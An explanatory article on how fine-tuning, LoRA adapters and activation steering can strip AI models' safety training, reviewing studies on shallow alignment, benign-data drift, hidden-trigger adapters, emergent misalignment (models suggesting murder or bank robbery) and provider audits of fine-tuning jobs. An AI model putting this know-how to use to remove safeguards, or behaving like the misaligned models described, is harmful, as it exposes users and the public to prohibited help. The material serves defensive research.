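# How user customization and steering features can undo the safety training of AI models

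## What can users change in a model, and which protections are at stake?

Customization features let people who did not build an AI model change how it behaves. A law firm can train a language model on its own contracts to write new drafts in its house style, and an illustrator can teach an image generator to draw a character she invented. Some of these features are paid services, while others are free programs that hobbyists run at home on downloaded models. Developers build in measures to stop a model from helping with crimes or producing abusive pictures, and users can weaken those measures through customization, either deliberately or by accident.

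A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, continues a text one fragment at a time. A diffusion model generates an image from noise step by step, guided by a text prompt. In both, training sets the weights, which are often billions of numbers. When a user enters a prompt, the program converts its words into lists of numbers called vectors, and the weights transform these layer after layer until text or a picture comes out. The intermediate results are called activations. A user can intervene on the prompt, the vectors, the weights or the activations, and deeper interventions can generally change more of the model's behavior.

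### From the prompt down to the weights

Everyone can change the prompt. Many image tools also offer prompt weighting, which lets users make parts of a prompt count more, less or negatively. Someone who asks for an empty beach and keeps getting bathers can give the word "people" a negative weight.

Users can also change the sampling settings. A language model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text, and the temperature setting controls how often the program picks an unlikely one. A copywriter can raise the temperature to get twenty different slogans, and a programmer can lower it to get the same answer every time. Image generators have similar settings for the random noise at the start and for how closely the picture should follow the prompt.

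Models represent words as vectors, and a user can add a new one. In textual inversion, the user supplies a few pictures of something, such as a particular chair, and a program searches for an input vector that makes the image model draw that chair, without changing the model itself. The vector then works like a word, so a furniture maker can put the chair in any room a prompt can describe. Prefix tuning is a similar technique for language models that places trained vectors in front of the prompt.

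Activation steering changes a model's activations, the internal values it computes from the input, while the model runs. The user supplies a vector, usually the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, and software adds it to the activations. Researchers use steering to test what a given direction in the activations does, and developers use it to make replies more formal or more cheerful without retraining the model. Steering requires access to the model's internals, so people mostly use it on models they run themselves.

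All of this leaves the weights as they were. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, does not. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheap way of doing it that hobbyists and companies now use widely. A model's weights sit in large tables, or matrices. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes such a matrix W and learns a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices:

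W' = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r, the rank, is small. B starts as all zeros, so the adapted model is identical to the original at first. Training adjusts only A and B.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16,777,216 numbers. With rank 8, by the count in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), A and B together hold 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or one number for every 256 in the original. For GPT-3, a large language model, Hu and colleagues cut the file stored for each customized version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. That file is a LoRA adapter, and it works only together with the original model. Despite its small size, an adapter can shift every entry in W, because the product BA is also a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. The low rank restricts only the pattern of the shifts. Users can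 train an adapter on examples or download one that a stranger has made, typically for an art style, a character or a specialist vocabulary.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight. The user again supplies examples, but training on them takes far more memory. A hospital group might do this to make a general model fluent in clinical notes, or a university might do it to teach the model a language that the original training data barely covered. Full fine-tuning is not sharply distinct from LoRA, because anyone can add BA to W once and save the sum as an ordinary model.

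In hosted fine-tuning, a provider trains a model on a customer's data and keeps the weights on its own machines. Under OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, customers supply example prompts with correct responses to train a model that more reliably gives the style and content they want. Microsoft uses LoRA for its hosted service, so its customers change models through adapters.

### Safety training, concept erasure and external safeguards

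Safety training follows the main training run and teaches a model to decline harmful requests, a behavior called refusal. It changes the same weights that hold the model's grammar and its knowledge of chemistry, rather than adding a separate component.

Concept erasure is a protection specific to image models. A developer edits the model, usually by retraining some of its weights, so that it no longer produces a chosen subject, style or kind of content, such as nudity or a living painter's style.

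An external safeguard is a filter or monitor that runs outside the model and cannot be altered by the user. It may check the prompt before the model receives it, check the output before the user sees it, or watch an account for signs of misuse. Providers often combine such filters with safety training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "defence-in-depth" for stacking independent layers so that the rest hold when one fails.

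Prompts, prompt weights and sampling settings cannot alter safety training or concept erasure. They can only produce an input or a random sample on which the protection fails. The same is true of a learned input vector, but the vector need not match any word, so an erasure aimed at words may miss it. Steering also leaves the weights unchanged, but after the prompt has gone in, it adds a vector that pushes the activations away from the refusal the safety-trained weights would have produced. LoRA adapters and full fine-tuning can overwrite the safety training and concept erasure themselves. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) makes a similar distinction, testing five attacks on the input and six on the activations or weights against methods for removing harmful capabilities.

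None of these features lets a user change or switch off an external safeguard that runs on someone else's machine. A filter on a provider's server checks a customized model's output just as it checks the original model's. Filters still miss some harmful output, and a customized model may write in a form that a filter handles badly.

### Who holds the weights

The provider of a hosted model sees the prompts and training data, can test a customized model before the customer uses it, and can refuse to customize the model or withdraw it afterward. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model, and its developer doesn't see the prompts or training data used after the download. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that users can trivially disable any filter supplied with such a model and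 can undo any safeguard inside it with enough fine-tuning. Defenses against tampering can therefore only make it harder.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it also released, because people download copies to machines the company does not control. Casper and colleagues counted more than three million downloads of that model a month.

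The same open-weight model can run behind a company's filters on one website and without any on a laptop. The protections in a given case depend on who holds the copy the user is talking to.

A provider can also close a feature altogether. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning on May 7, 2026 to organizations that had not used it before. From January 6, 2027, active customers will also be unable to start new training jobs. Models already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. Nobody can close fine-tuning in this way for an open-weight model.

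### Deliberate and accidental removal

Users may follow the same steps whether they remove a model's safeguards on purpose or by accident. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) treats both kinds of unsafe change as the problem to solve. Its test suite puts 21 open-weight language models through nine kinds of tampering.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety by accident. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in their own tests that benign training examples can compromise the safety of a model that had learned to refuse. They call the wider phenomenon safety alignment drift, a shift away from the original safety policy that needs no hidden trigger. A model that drifts may start to answer harmful requests or to refuse harmless ones.

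In a mixed case, a malicious uploader can publish an adapter with a hidden trigger, which is then installed by a user who means no harm. The trigger is a phrase or topic that switches on behavior the user doesn't know about.

The user's intent matters mostly for choosing a defense. A company that damages its model's safety training by accident has good reason to run a safety test afterwards and fix any problems it finds. Someone who is trying to remove the model's refusals will skip the test, and will try another method if the first one fails.

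### Attack success rate

Most measurements of language models in this field use the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Researchers give the model the same list of requests before and after a change and count how many it answers each time. They use the term even when nobody attacked the model, such as when a company fine-tuned it on harmless data.

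A method's measured success rate depends on how attempts are counted. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison in which one method got a single graded response per request, while the other could use up to 392 and in effect needed only one to succeed. If a request has a 1 percent chance of succeeding on each try, 392 tries raise the chance of at least one success to 98 percent. Such rates measure different things, so comparing them shows very little about which method is stronger.

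A worse problem is the grading. Researchers often have thousands of responses to sort, so they leave it to an automated judge, usually another language model, to decide what counts as harmful. The judge misses some harmful answers and wrongly flags some harmless ones. If α is the true success rate, then on average

measured rate = (share of harmful answers caught) × α + (share of harmless answers wrongly flagged) × (1 − α)

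Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both produce harmful answers half the time, with a judge that is right 80 percent of the time on each. The measured rate of harmful answers is 46 percent for the first system and 60 percent for the second. These figures imply that the judge catches 76 percent of harmful answers and wrongly flags 16 percent of harmless ones on the first system, against 90 and 30 percent on the second. Their paper covers only prompting attacks, but the same problem could easily arise when comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, since fine-tuning changes how a model writes and so may change how often the judge errs.

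Estimates of how often judges err differ widely. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study by researchers at the Technical University of Munich and elsewhere, gathered human labels for more than 6,000 responses from four open-weight models and compared them with four judges' verdicts. On sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did only slightly better than chance. The judge from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful test requests, was right as little as 45 percent of the time on one model's replies to undisguised requests. In one comparison, the attack with the highest measured success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for harmless responses judged harmful.

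That sample was hard to grade, though, because people labeled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so most of the plain refusals, which are easy to grade, were missing. The labelers also counted a response as harmful if it tried to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked, so a "success" in these figures may be useless to a criminal. In a smaller human check for *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), judges matched the human labels between 69 and 90 percent of the time. The HarmBench judge matched them 82 percent of the time on one set of responses and 90 percent on another. Judges this accurate will detect fine-tuning that turns most of a model's refusals into answers, but a ten-point gap between two defenses may be due entirely to judge error.

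## Why does a little fine-tuning weaken refusals?

In 2023, OpenAI began selling fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, and Meta was encouraging developers to adapt its open-weight Llama 2 models. Both companies had put a lot of work into safety training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested how much of that training would remain after a customer fine-tuned the models on their own data.

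The test set contained 330 harmful requests, covering 11 kinds of use that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The "harmfulness rate" is the share of responses that scored 5. It is stricter than the attack success rate, because a response that goes along with a request but gives little help can score below 5.

The harshest condition trained each model on a few harmful requests paired with harmful answers, none of which appeared in the test. Training on ten such examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8 to 88.8 percent and cost less than $0.20. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, the smallest Llama 2 chat model, fine-tuning all the weights on ten examples took only five updates and raised the rate from 0.3 to 50 percent. The other conditions used popular datasets not designed to do harm.

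| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo: rate | GPT-3.5 Turbo: mean score | Llama-2-7b-Chat: rate | Llama-2-7b-Chat: mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 1.13 → 4.75 | 0.3% → 50.0% | 1.06 → 3.58 |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 1.13 → 4.82 | 0.3% → 80.0% | 1.06 → 4.54 |
| Alpaca (everyday instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 1.29 → 2.47 | 0.3% → 16.1% | 1.05 → 1.79 |
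| Dolly (everyday instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 1.25 → 2.11 | 0.6% → 12.1% | 1.05 → 1.61 |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about pictures) | not tested | not tested | 0% → 18.8% | 1.05 → 1.95 |

The starting values differ because the researchers used a different system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, for each kind of data.

Ten examples are too few to teach a model how to write malware, run a fraud and do everything else on a list of 330 requests, so the model must have learned those abilities in its main training. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief by the same researchers, concludes that fine-tuning removed the safeguards and exposed behavior that was already there. The brief also argues that a hosted model that customers can fine-tune is much closer in risk to an open-weight model than the usual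 contrast between "closed" and "open" suggests.

The harmless datasets did less damage than the harmful examples, but that finding is more troubling for an ordinary business. Qi and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on the harmless datasets for a single pass, using the officially recommended settings. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened its safeguards more. Safeguards against malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others. Mixing examples of refusals into the Alpaca dataset lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 31.8 to about 20 percent, still above the 5.5 percent measured before any fine-tuning. The researchers also found that some training data with nothing openly harmful in it could do nearly as much damage as the harmful examples, which makes training jobs harder to screen.

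### Harmless data and newer models

In November 2026, Cao, Lyu and colleagues ran the harmless-data experiment on a much larger scale in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight newer open-weight chat models, each with between 8 and 32 billion weights. Most versions used LoRA adapters trained on 1,600 examples. They then tested each version on 288 harmful requests. In 84 versions, the share of requests answered was at least ten percentage points higher than before fine-tuning.

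The kind of data mattered a great deal. Alpaca had this effect in all 21 LoRA versions of the seven main models, Dolly in 18 of 21, and Code-Alpaca, a set of programming requests, in 15. The median rises were 22, 22 and 15 points. School math problems and medical exam questions mostly left refusals unchanged. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for instance, declined to explain how to rob a bank both before and after training on the math problems, but after the same amount of training on Alpaca it began to set out a plan.

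Customers cannot rely on this, though. Training on the same math problems weakened refusals in one model, OLMo-2-13B, by 23 to 35 points. Repeating a run with a different random seed changed the result by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26, so a company that has tested one fine-tuned version should test again when it retrains. Full fine-tuning did more harm than LoRA. The two models that Cao and colleagues fully fine-tuned answered between 41 and 84 percent of the harmful requests. No human checked the grading, but two automated judges from different developers agreed on 98.7 percent of the LoRA versions' answers, and judge error is unlikely to explain such large increases in harmful answers.

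*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the month before, reports very little change in three small models trained on a cleaned-up version of Alpaca. On a standard list of harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a mean harm score of 1.13 afterward, on a scale from 1 to 5. But when Cao and colleagues trained the same model on Alpaca and similar sets, the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 0.7 percent to between 34 and 59 percent. The two experiments differ in the version of Alpaca, the length of training and the grading, and neither paper tests which of these accounts for the gap. Harmless fine-tuning therefore weakens refusals in many runs but not in others, even on the same model.

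Wang, Hu and colleagues then looked for harmless data that would seriously damage a model's safety. They explain that fine-tuning moves a model from the response it would have given toward the response in the example. The model would have answered a typical Alpaca question anyway, so there is no refusal to unlearn. Some harmless questions, however, sound dangerous enough that the model tends to refuse them. Pairing such a question with an ordinary helpful answer trains the model to answer where it would have refused. This can also make it answer requests that really are harmful, an effect the researchers call safety offset learning.

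Data of this kind raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's mean harm score to between 2.7 and 2.8 on three test sets, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct's to about 2. Openly harmful training data raised both models' scores to about 4.6 on one of those sets. To have this effect, the training questions had to be ones the original model often refused. In four matched datasets, it refused 6, 18, 49 and 88 percent of the questions, and the harm score after training rose in the same order, from 1.07 to 2.03. If the questions shared a superficial feature, the model could learn to answer questions with that feature and keep refusing the rest. In two runs with almost equal initial refusal rates, the attack success rate was 5 percent with such a feature and 69 percent without one. These experiments used one run per condition, so only the large differences are meaningful.

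The finding matters for a legitimate use of fine-tuning. A pharmacy whose chatbot keeps refusing to discuss maximum doses might well train it on questions it should have answered, and those examples would have the same property that weakened refusals here. The researchers built their questions artificially, so it is unknown how often a real customer's data has this effect.

Models that take sound as input have the same weakness as text-only models, as *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) describes.

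### The first few words

A language model writes one token, a word or a piece of a word, at a time. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mostly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer. They call this shallow safety alignment, and they think it explains why a little fine-tuning can undo safety training.

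The safety-trained model Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 percent of its responses to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Forcing the base model, which has had no safety training, to start its answers with a refusal phrase cut its harmfulness rate from 68.6 percent to between 2.1 and 16.4 percent, depending on the phrase. The base model had learned from ordinary text that people who write "I cannot help with that" rarely go on to help. Forcing the safety-trained model to start with the first five tokens of a harmful answer led it to continue harmfully 42.1 percent of the time. Forty tokens raised this to 57 percent.

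They also measured where the two models differ. If P stands for the safety-trained model's probabilities for the next token at some point in a harmful answer, and Q for the base model's, the Kullback–Leibler divergence

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(token) × log [P(token) / Q(token)]

is zero when the two agree and grows as they part. It was high over the first few tokens and much lower after that. Further into a harmful answer, in other words, the safety-trained model behaves much like one that never had safety training.

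Common training methods give a model little reason to learn to stop partway through a harmful answer. People who write example refusals do not begin with half a harmful answer and then break off. Reinforcement learning rewards or penalizes a model for its own answers. A model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalized for what would follow one.

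A toy example, with invented numbers, shows how fragile the result is. Suppose a model opens with a refusal on 99 percent of harmful requests and never helps after such an opening. In the remaining cases it answers 90 percent of the time. Then

share of harmful requests answered = (1 − 0.99) × 0.90 = 0.9 percent

Now suppose fine-tuning cuts refusal openings to 50 percent and changes nothing else:

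share of harmful requests answered = (1 − 0.50) × 0.90 = 45 percent

The model answers fifty times as many harmful requests, although its behavior after the opening is exactly what it was.

When Qi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the training signal was strongest at the first few tokens, where the model's preference for refusing differed most from the example text. The probabilities of those tokens also changed most. The attack success rate rose from 1.5 percent before training to 22.4 percent after two weight updates, 76.4 percent after four and 87.9 percent after six. Harmless instruction data probably affects the same tokens less strongly, since nearly every example begins by answering directly.

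### Does the model forget what is harmful?

In 2023, Qi and colleagues suggested two possible reasons why fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. Either the model forgets its safety training, or training it to be helpful conflicts with the training that made it refuse. Results from Cao and colleagues' 138 models count against the first explanation.

The test uses probes. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations and gives a score for how harmful the request looks. Cao and colleagues fitted probes to each original model and then applied them, unchanged, to its fine-tuned versions. They took readings at two places: the last token of the user's request, and the last of the formatting tokens that chat software inserts before the answer begins. The model computes the first word of its answer at that second place. For each they calculated

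separation = (mean score of harmful requests − mean score of harmless requests) / spread of the scores

and divided the separation after fine-tuning by the separation before. A ratio of 1 means that the old probe still tells the two kinds of request apart as well as ever.

The ratio at the end of the request stayed between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 versions, including one that answered 91.7 percent of harmful requests. Just before the answer, the median ratio was 0.87 in versions whose refusals held and 0.38 in versions whose refusals had weakened. The ratio at this later point was lower in versions that had started to answer more harmful requests (a rank correlation of −0.87, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering). Within a single model, the requests it went on to answer had shifted furthest toward the harmless side.

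So the activations still carry the information that a request is harmful, and the change comes late, where the answer starts. This fits shallow alignment well but does not prove it, because a probe can detect information that the model does not use. The researchers also do not claim that the shift causes the weaker refusals. On requests from sources not used to train the probes, the ratio at the end of the request also dropped somewhat, to a median of 0.84 where refusals had weakened.

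*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) surveys several other proposed explanations. One is that safety training depends on a small fraction of the weights, which later training easily disturbs. Another is that a model reverts toward the patterns of its main training, which involved vastly more data. A third is that the effect depends on how similar the customer's data is to the original safety training data. Shallow alignment could be true alongside any of these.

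### Two remedies and how far they held

If the problem is in the first few tokens of an answer, a developer could extend safety training past them or stop fine-tuning from changing them. Qi and colleagues (2024) tried both approaches.

For the first remedy, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 artificial examples of harmful answers that break off into refusals, along with ordinary instructions to keep the model useful. When an attack forced the response to begin with five harmful tokens, its success rate fell from 42.1 to 2.8 percent. With forty tokens, it fell from 57 to 4.5 percent. The model lost little quality on ordinary tasks, and its safety held up better under later fine-tuning on harmless data, though fine-tuning on harmful data still broke it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) has since extended the effect further into the response with a staged training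 method, which suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard training. Whether this approach can make safety survive a determined attempt at fine-tuning is a question for research on hardened models.

The second remedy changes the fine-tuning itself. Ordinary training pushes up the probability of every token in the example answers. The modified version multiplies the push at each token by a weight

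w = 2σ(β × [log p_original − log p_new])

where p_original and p_new are the probabilities that the original and the fine-tuned model give to that token, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At the start the two probabilities are equal, so w is 1 and training proceeds as usual. As the token becomes more likely than it originally was, w shrinks. How fast depends on β. The researchers set β to 2 for the second to fifth tokens, where a token that has become 2.7 times as likely gets a weight of only 0.24. Later in the answer they set it to 0.1, and the same token would keep a weight of 0.95. The opening of the answer therefore stays close to the original model's while the rest is free to change.

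With ordinary training on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat reached an attack success rate of 88.9 percent and Google's Gemma-1.1-7B-IT reached 81.6 percent. The constrained version kept them at 4.6 and 1.9 percent. It helped with harmless data too. After ordinary training to summarize chat conversations, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 23.4 percent of harmful requests, against 3.2 percent with the constraint, and the summaries were almost as good. The cost was larger on math problems, where Llama's accuracy came to 37.4 percent instead of 41.7. (Gemma barely lost any safety from the same chat summaries under ordinary training, so the choice of model matters along with the choice of data.)

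These are good results, but they apply only where the provider runs the training, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can leave the constraint out. The protection also has a known gap on hosted services. *Safety Offset Learning* cites 2026 work by Kazdan and colleagues in which training data got past defenses that act only on the first tokens.

### Emergent misalignment

Besides weakening refusals, fine-tuning can have other unexpected effects. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests whose answers contained security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. For example, it suggested that a user who was fed up with their husband have him killed. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours*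 (2026), which covered the work's publication in *Nature*, reports that on a small set of harmless questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, some newer models did so about 50 percent of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did.

Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Toulouse Business School told Science Media Centre Spain that such a model may keep refusing openly harmful requests while giving harmful answers to innocent ones. A test of the attack success rate would miss this because it uses only harmful requests.

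Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that it has little to do with code. They generated wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Training GPT-4o on the wrong advice from any one field made it broadly misaligned, while training on correct advice did not. A model trained on wrong car advice suggested bank robbery to someone who needed money. A version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training became misaligned to a similar degree, so emergent misalignment cannot be just a loss of refusals. Unlike synthetic wrong answers, data written by people caused broad misalignment only in models that had become slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned to begin with, which is some reassurance for ordinary customers.

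They argue that the training strengthens a character the model had already learned to imitate. They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many separate features. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", stood out. Adding it to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them. Training the insecure-code model further on about 200 harmless examples also removed the misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models, where strengthening a single feature could produce misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time. They searched a million web documents for the likely source and kept finding stories about villains and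 domination.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute this account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They measured how far each test question lay from the training data in the original model's activations. The greater the distance, the less malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. A model told to play an evil character showed no such pattern. Recasting advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content reduced misalignment by 52.5 percent on average. They also extracted a "misalignment direction" from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on bad medical advice. This made the second model worse, whereas it should have helped if a single persona explained every case.

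The two accounts are more compatible than their authors suggest. Fine-tuning could change a persona feature, and distance from the training data could determine which questions activate it. But other researchers have begun to question the measurements behind both accounts. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment and found it highly sensitive to superficial traits of the training data. In their experiments, the quick recovery after training on a little good data largely vanished once they controlled for response length, which is a reason for caution about the figure of 200 examples.

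In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tried to make the measurements comparable. They trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and tracked eight kinds of bad behavior, such as deception, discrimination and flattery, along with refusals and general ability. Control models trained on the same prompts with good answers showed almost no misalignment, so fine-tuning on a given topic does not by itself explain the effect. Two models with the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways. Domingues and colleagues observe that each explanation has support from a different mix of models and data, so nobody can yet say which is right.

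### Who sells hosted fine-tuning now?

In January 2024, Stanford HAI listed OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon as companies that offered fine-tuning or had announced plans to. OpenAI is now phasing it out. It stopped offering fine-tuning to new organizations in May 2026, and on July 2 it did the same for customers who had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.

OpenAI will end new fine-tuning jobs on January 6, 2027. On January 14, it will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions, along with the models fine-tuned from them. A company that fine-tunes GPT-4.1 at the last moment will be able to use the result for little more than a week, unless it can arrange dedicated capacity with OpenAI.

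*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email in which OpenAI explained the decision to developers. OpenAI said that newer models follow instructions and formats much better, that prompting has become cheaper and faster, and that it was "seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". Neither the quoted passage nor OpenAI's public notice gives safety as a reason.

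Other large providers, including Microsoft, still offer fine-tuning. According to Sawers, in May 2026 Google offered managed fine-tuning of its Gemini models through its Vertex AI service, and Amazon offered it for Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock.

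## Can a provider catch harmful fine-tuning jobs?

A provider of hosted fine-tuning can try to stop a harmful job by choosing its customers, screening their training data, testing each finished model before release and watching how the customer uses it. OpenAI and Microsoft describe checks on the data or the model in their public documentation, but less is public about how providers choose customers.

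### Vetting customers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on the most severe risks from its models, lists "trust-based access" as one possible safeguard against malicious users. This means giving access only to people who are unlikely to misuse the model.

Catching harmful fine-tuning jobs may get harder as a service grows. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, launched a fine-tuning service called Tinker in October 2025. *Mira Murati's AI Lab Releases Its First Product* (Crouse, 2025) described a private beta that organizations could join by contacting the company, so the company had a chance to look at each applicant. Tinker became generally available on December 12, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025).

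Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) covers the company's own models, including when customers use them through Tinker. Customers may not remove a model's safeguards to produce prohibited content, and they are responsible for anyone who uses the model through their products. The policy describes no procedure for checking who a customer is or what a training file contains. The rules may give the company grounds to act after misuse, but they won't stop a first harmful job.

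Even strict vetting would do little to prevent harmful fine-tuning of some of the models on Tinker. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines made its own model, Inkling, available on Tinker in July 2026 and also published the full weights. Anyone refused access to Tinker could train Inkling elsewhere.

OpenAI's phase-out of fine-tuning has a side effect on vetting: nobody can open an account there today just to train away a model's refusals.

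### Checking the data and the finished model

In documentation from March 2025, Microsoft describes one check before training and one after. Before training, it screens the customer's data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If it finds material above a set severity level, the job fails and the customer receives a message naming the categories. After training, Microsoft tests the model and decides whether the customer may deploy it. Customers cannot change the thresholds, even if they have arranged different content filters for their account.

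Those checks now cover some customers who might otherwise have gone to OpenAI. Microsoft invited developers to bring their GPT-4o training data to its service by March 31, 2026, and told them it would be the only company offering fine-tuning of that model from April.

OpenAI tests every fine-tuned model in 13 categories, including hate, harassment, instructions for self-harm, advice on committing crimes and sexual content involving minors. If a model misses the pass threshold in any category, OpenAI blocks its deployment and tells the customer which categories it failed. OpenAI publishes the categories but not the thresholds, and it advises customers to run their own tests as well. Developers' complaints on its forum show that OpenAI also rejects some training files as unsafe before training begins.

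After deployment, the provider can still use external safeguards on the customized model.

### Why single examples are the wrong thing to judge

*Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2025) showed that checks that judge each training example or answer separately are limited in principle.

Ordinary training data poses a similar problem even without an attacker. A reviewer could correctly approve every example in the Alpaca dataset, yet it weakened refusals in many of the models trained on it. The damage came from the combined effect of the examples, so a provider has to check the whole dataset and the resulting model.

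Testing a model with a fixed list of harmful requests will miss misbehavior that occurs only when a prompt contains a certain phrase, if that phrase is not on the list. The training data usually contains clues to what the list is missing, so a tester who has read the data can write questions to match it. Asking the original model the same questions helps show whether training caused the behavior.

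### An AI agent that audits the whole job

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, had a language model do roughly this. Their auditor was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, with instructions and a set of tools but no special training. It chose which tools to use and in what order.

The auditor could open training examples one at a time, or have another model read the entire dataset in batches and report suspicious lines, which helps when a few bad examples are mixed in with many good ones. It could send any prompt to both the original and the fine-tuned model and compare the replies. It could also run the 330 harmful requests from Qi and colleagues' experiments, as written or adapted to something it had noticed in the data, and write small programs to help with this. At the end, it gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10, with reasons.

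In one audit, the agent noticed an unusual format in the training examples and used it to send the same harmful request to the original and fine-tuned models. The original model asked for clarification, but the fine-tuned model answered. A standard safety test would have missed this because its questions are in ordinary English.

Egler and colleagues tested the auditor on 13 models that they had trained through OpenAI's service. Eight reproduced published attacks and had got past the existing checks. For most of these eight, OpenAI's moderation filter flagged nothing in the training data. One dataset mixed a few harmful examples into ordinary ones, and the filter flagged only ordinary ones, including a passage reflecting on what death is.

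The other five models were harmless, but this was not always easy to tell. Two were trained on general instruction data, one of them on Alpaca. The other three were trained on data about proteins and disease, the Kashmiri language, and insecure code written for teaching.

The auditor examined each model 20 times, for a total of 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of harmless ones. When it had all its tools and a score of 9 or more counted as an alarm, it raised an alarm in 56.2 percent of the audits of harmful models and 1 percent of the audits of harmless ones. The table shows how the detection rate depended on the tools and on how many false alarms the researchers allowed.

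| What the auditor could use | Detection with no false alarms | Detection at 1% false alarms | Detection at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safety test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, questions and adapted safety test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All of these, plus dataset summaries and programs | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
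| Ten audits with data and questions, then a final audit | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

The auditor did poorly with only the standard test or only the training data. Detection roughly doubled once the auditor could read the data and then adapt the test to it, which supports examining both. More tools did not always help, though, because they also gave the auditor more reasons to suspect harmless models.

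Some of those worries had a basis. The model trained on Kashmiri occasionally answered harmful requests, though too incoherently to be much use. The auditor also gave the protein model high scores because it mistook the training data for false medical information.

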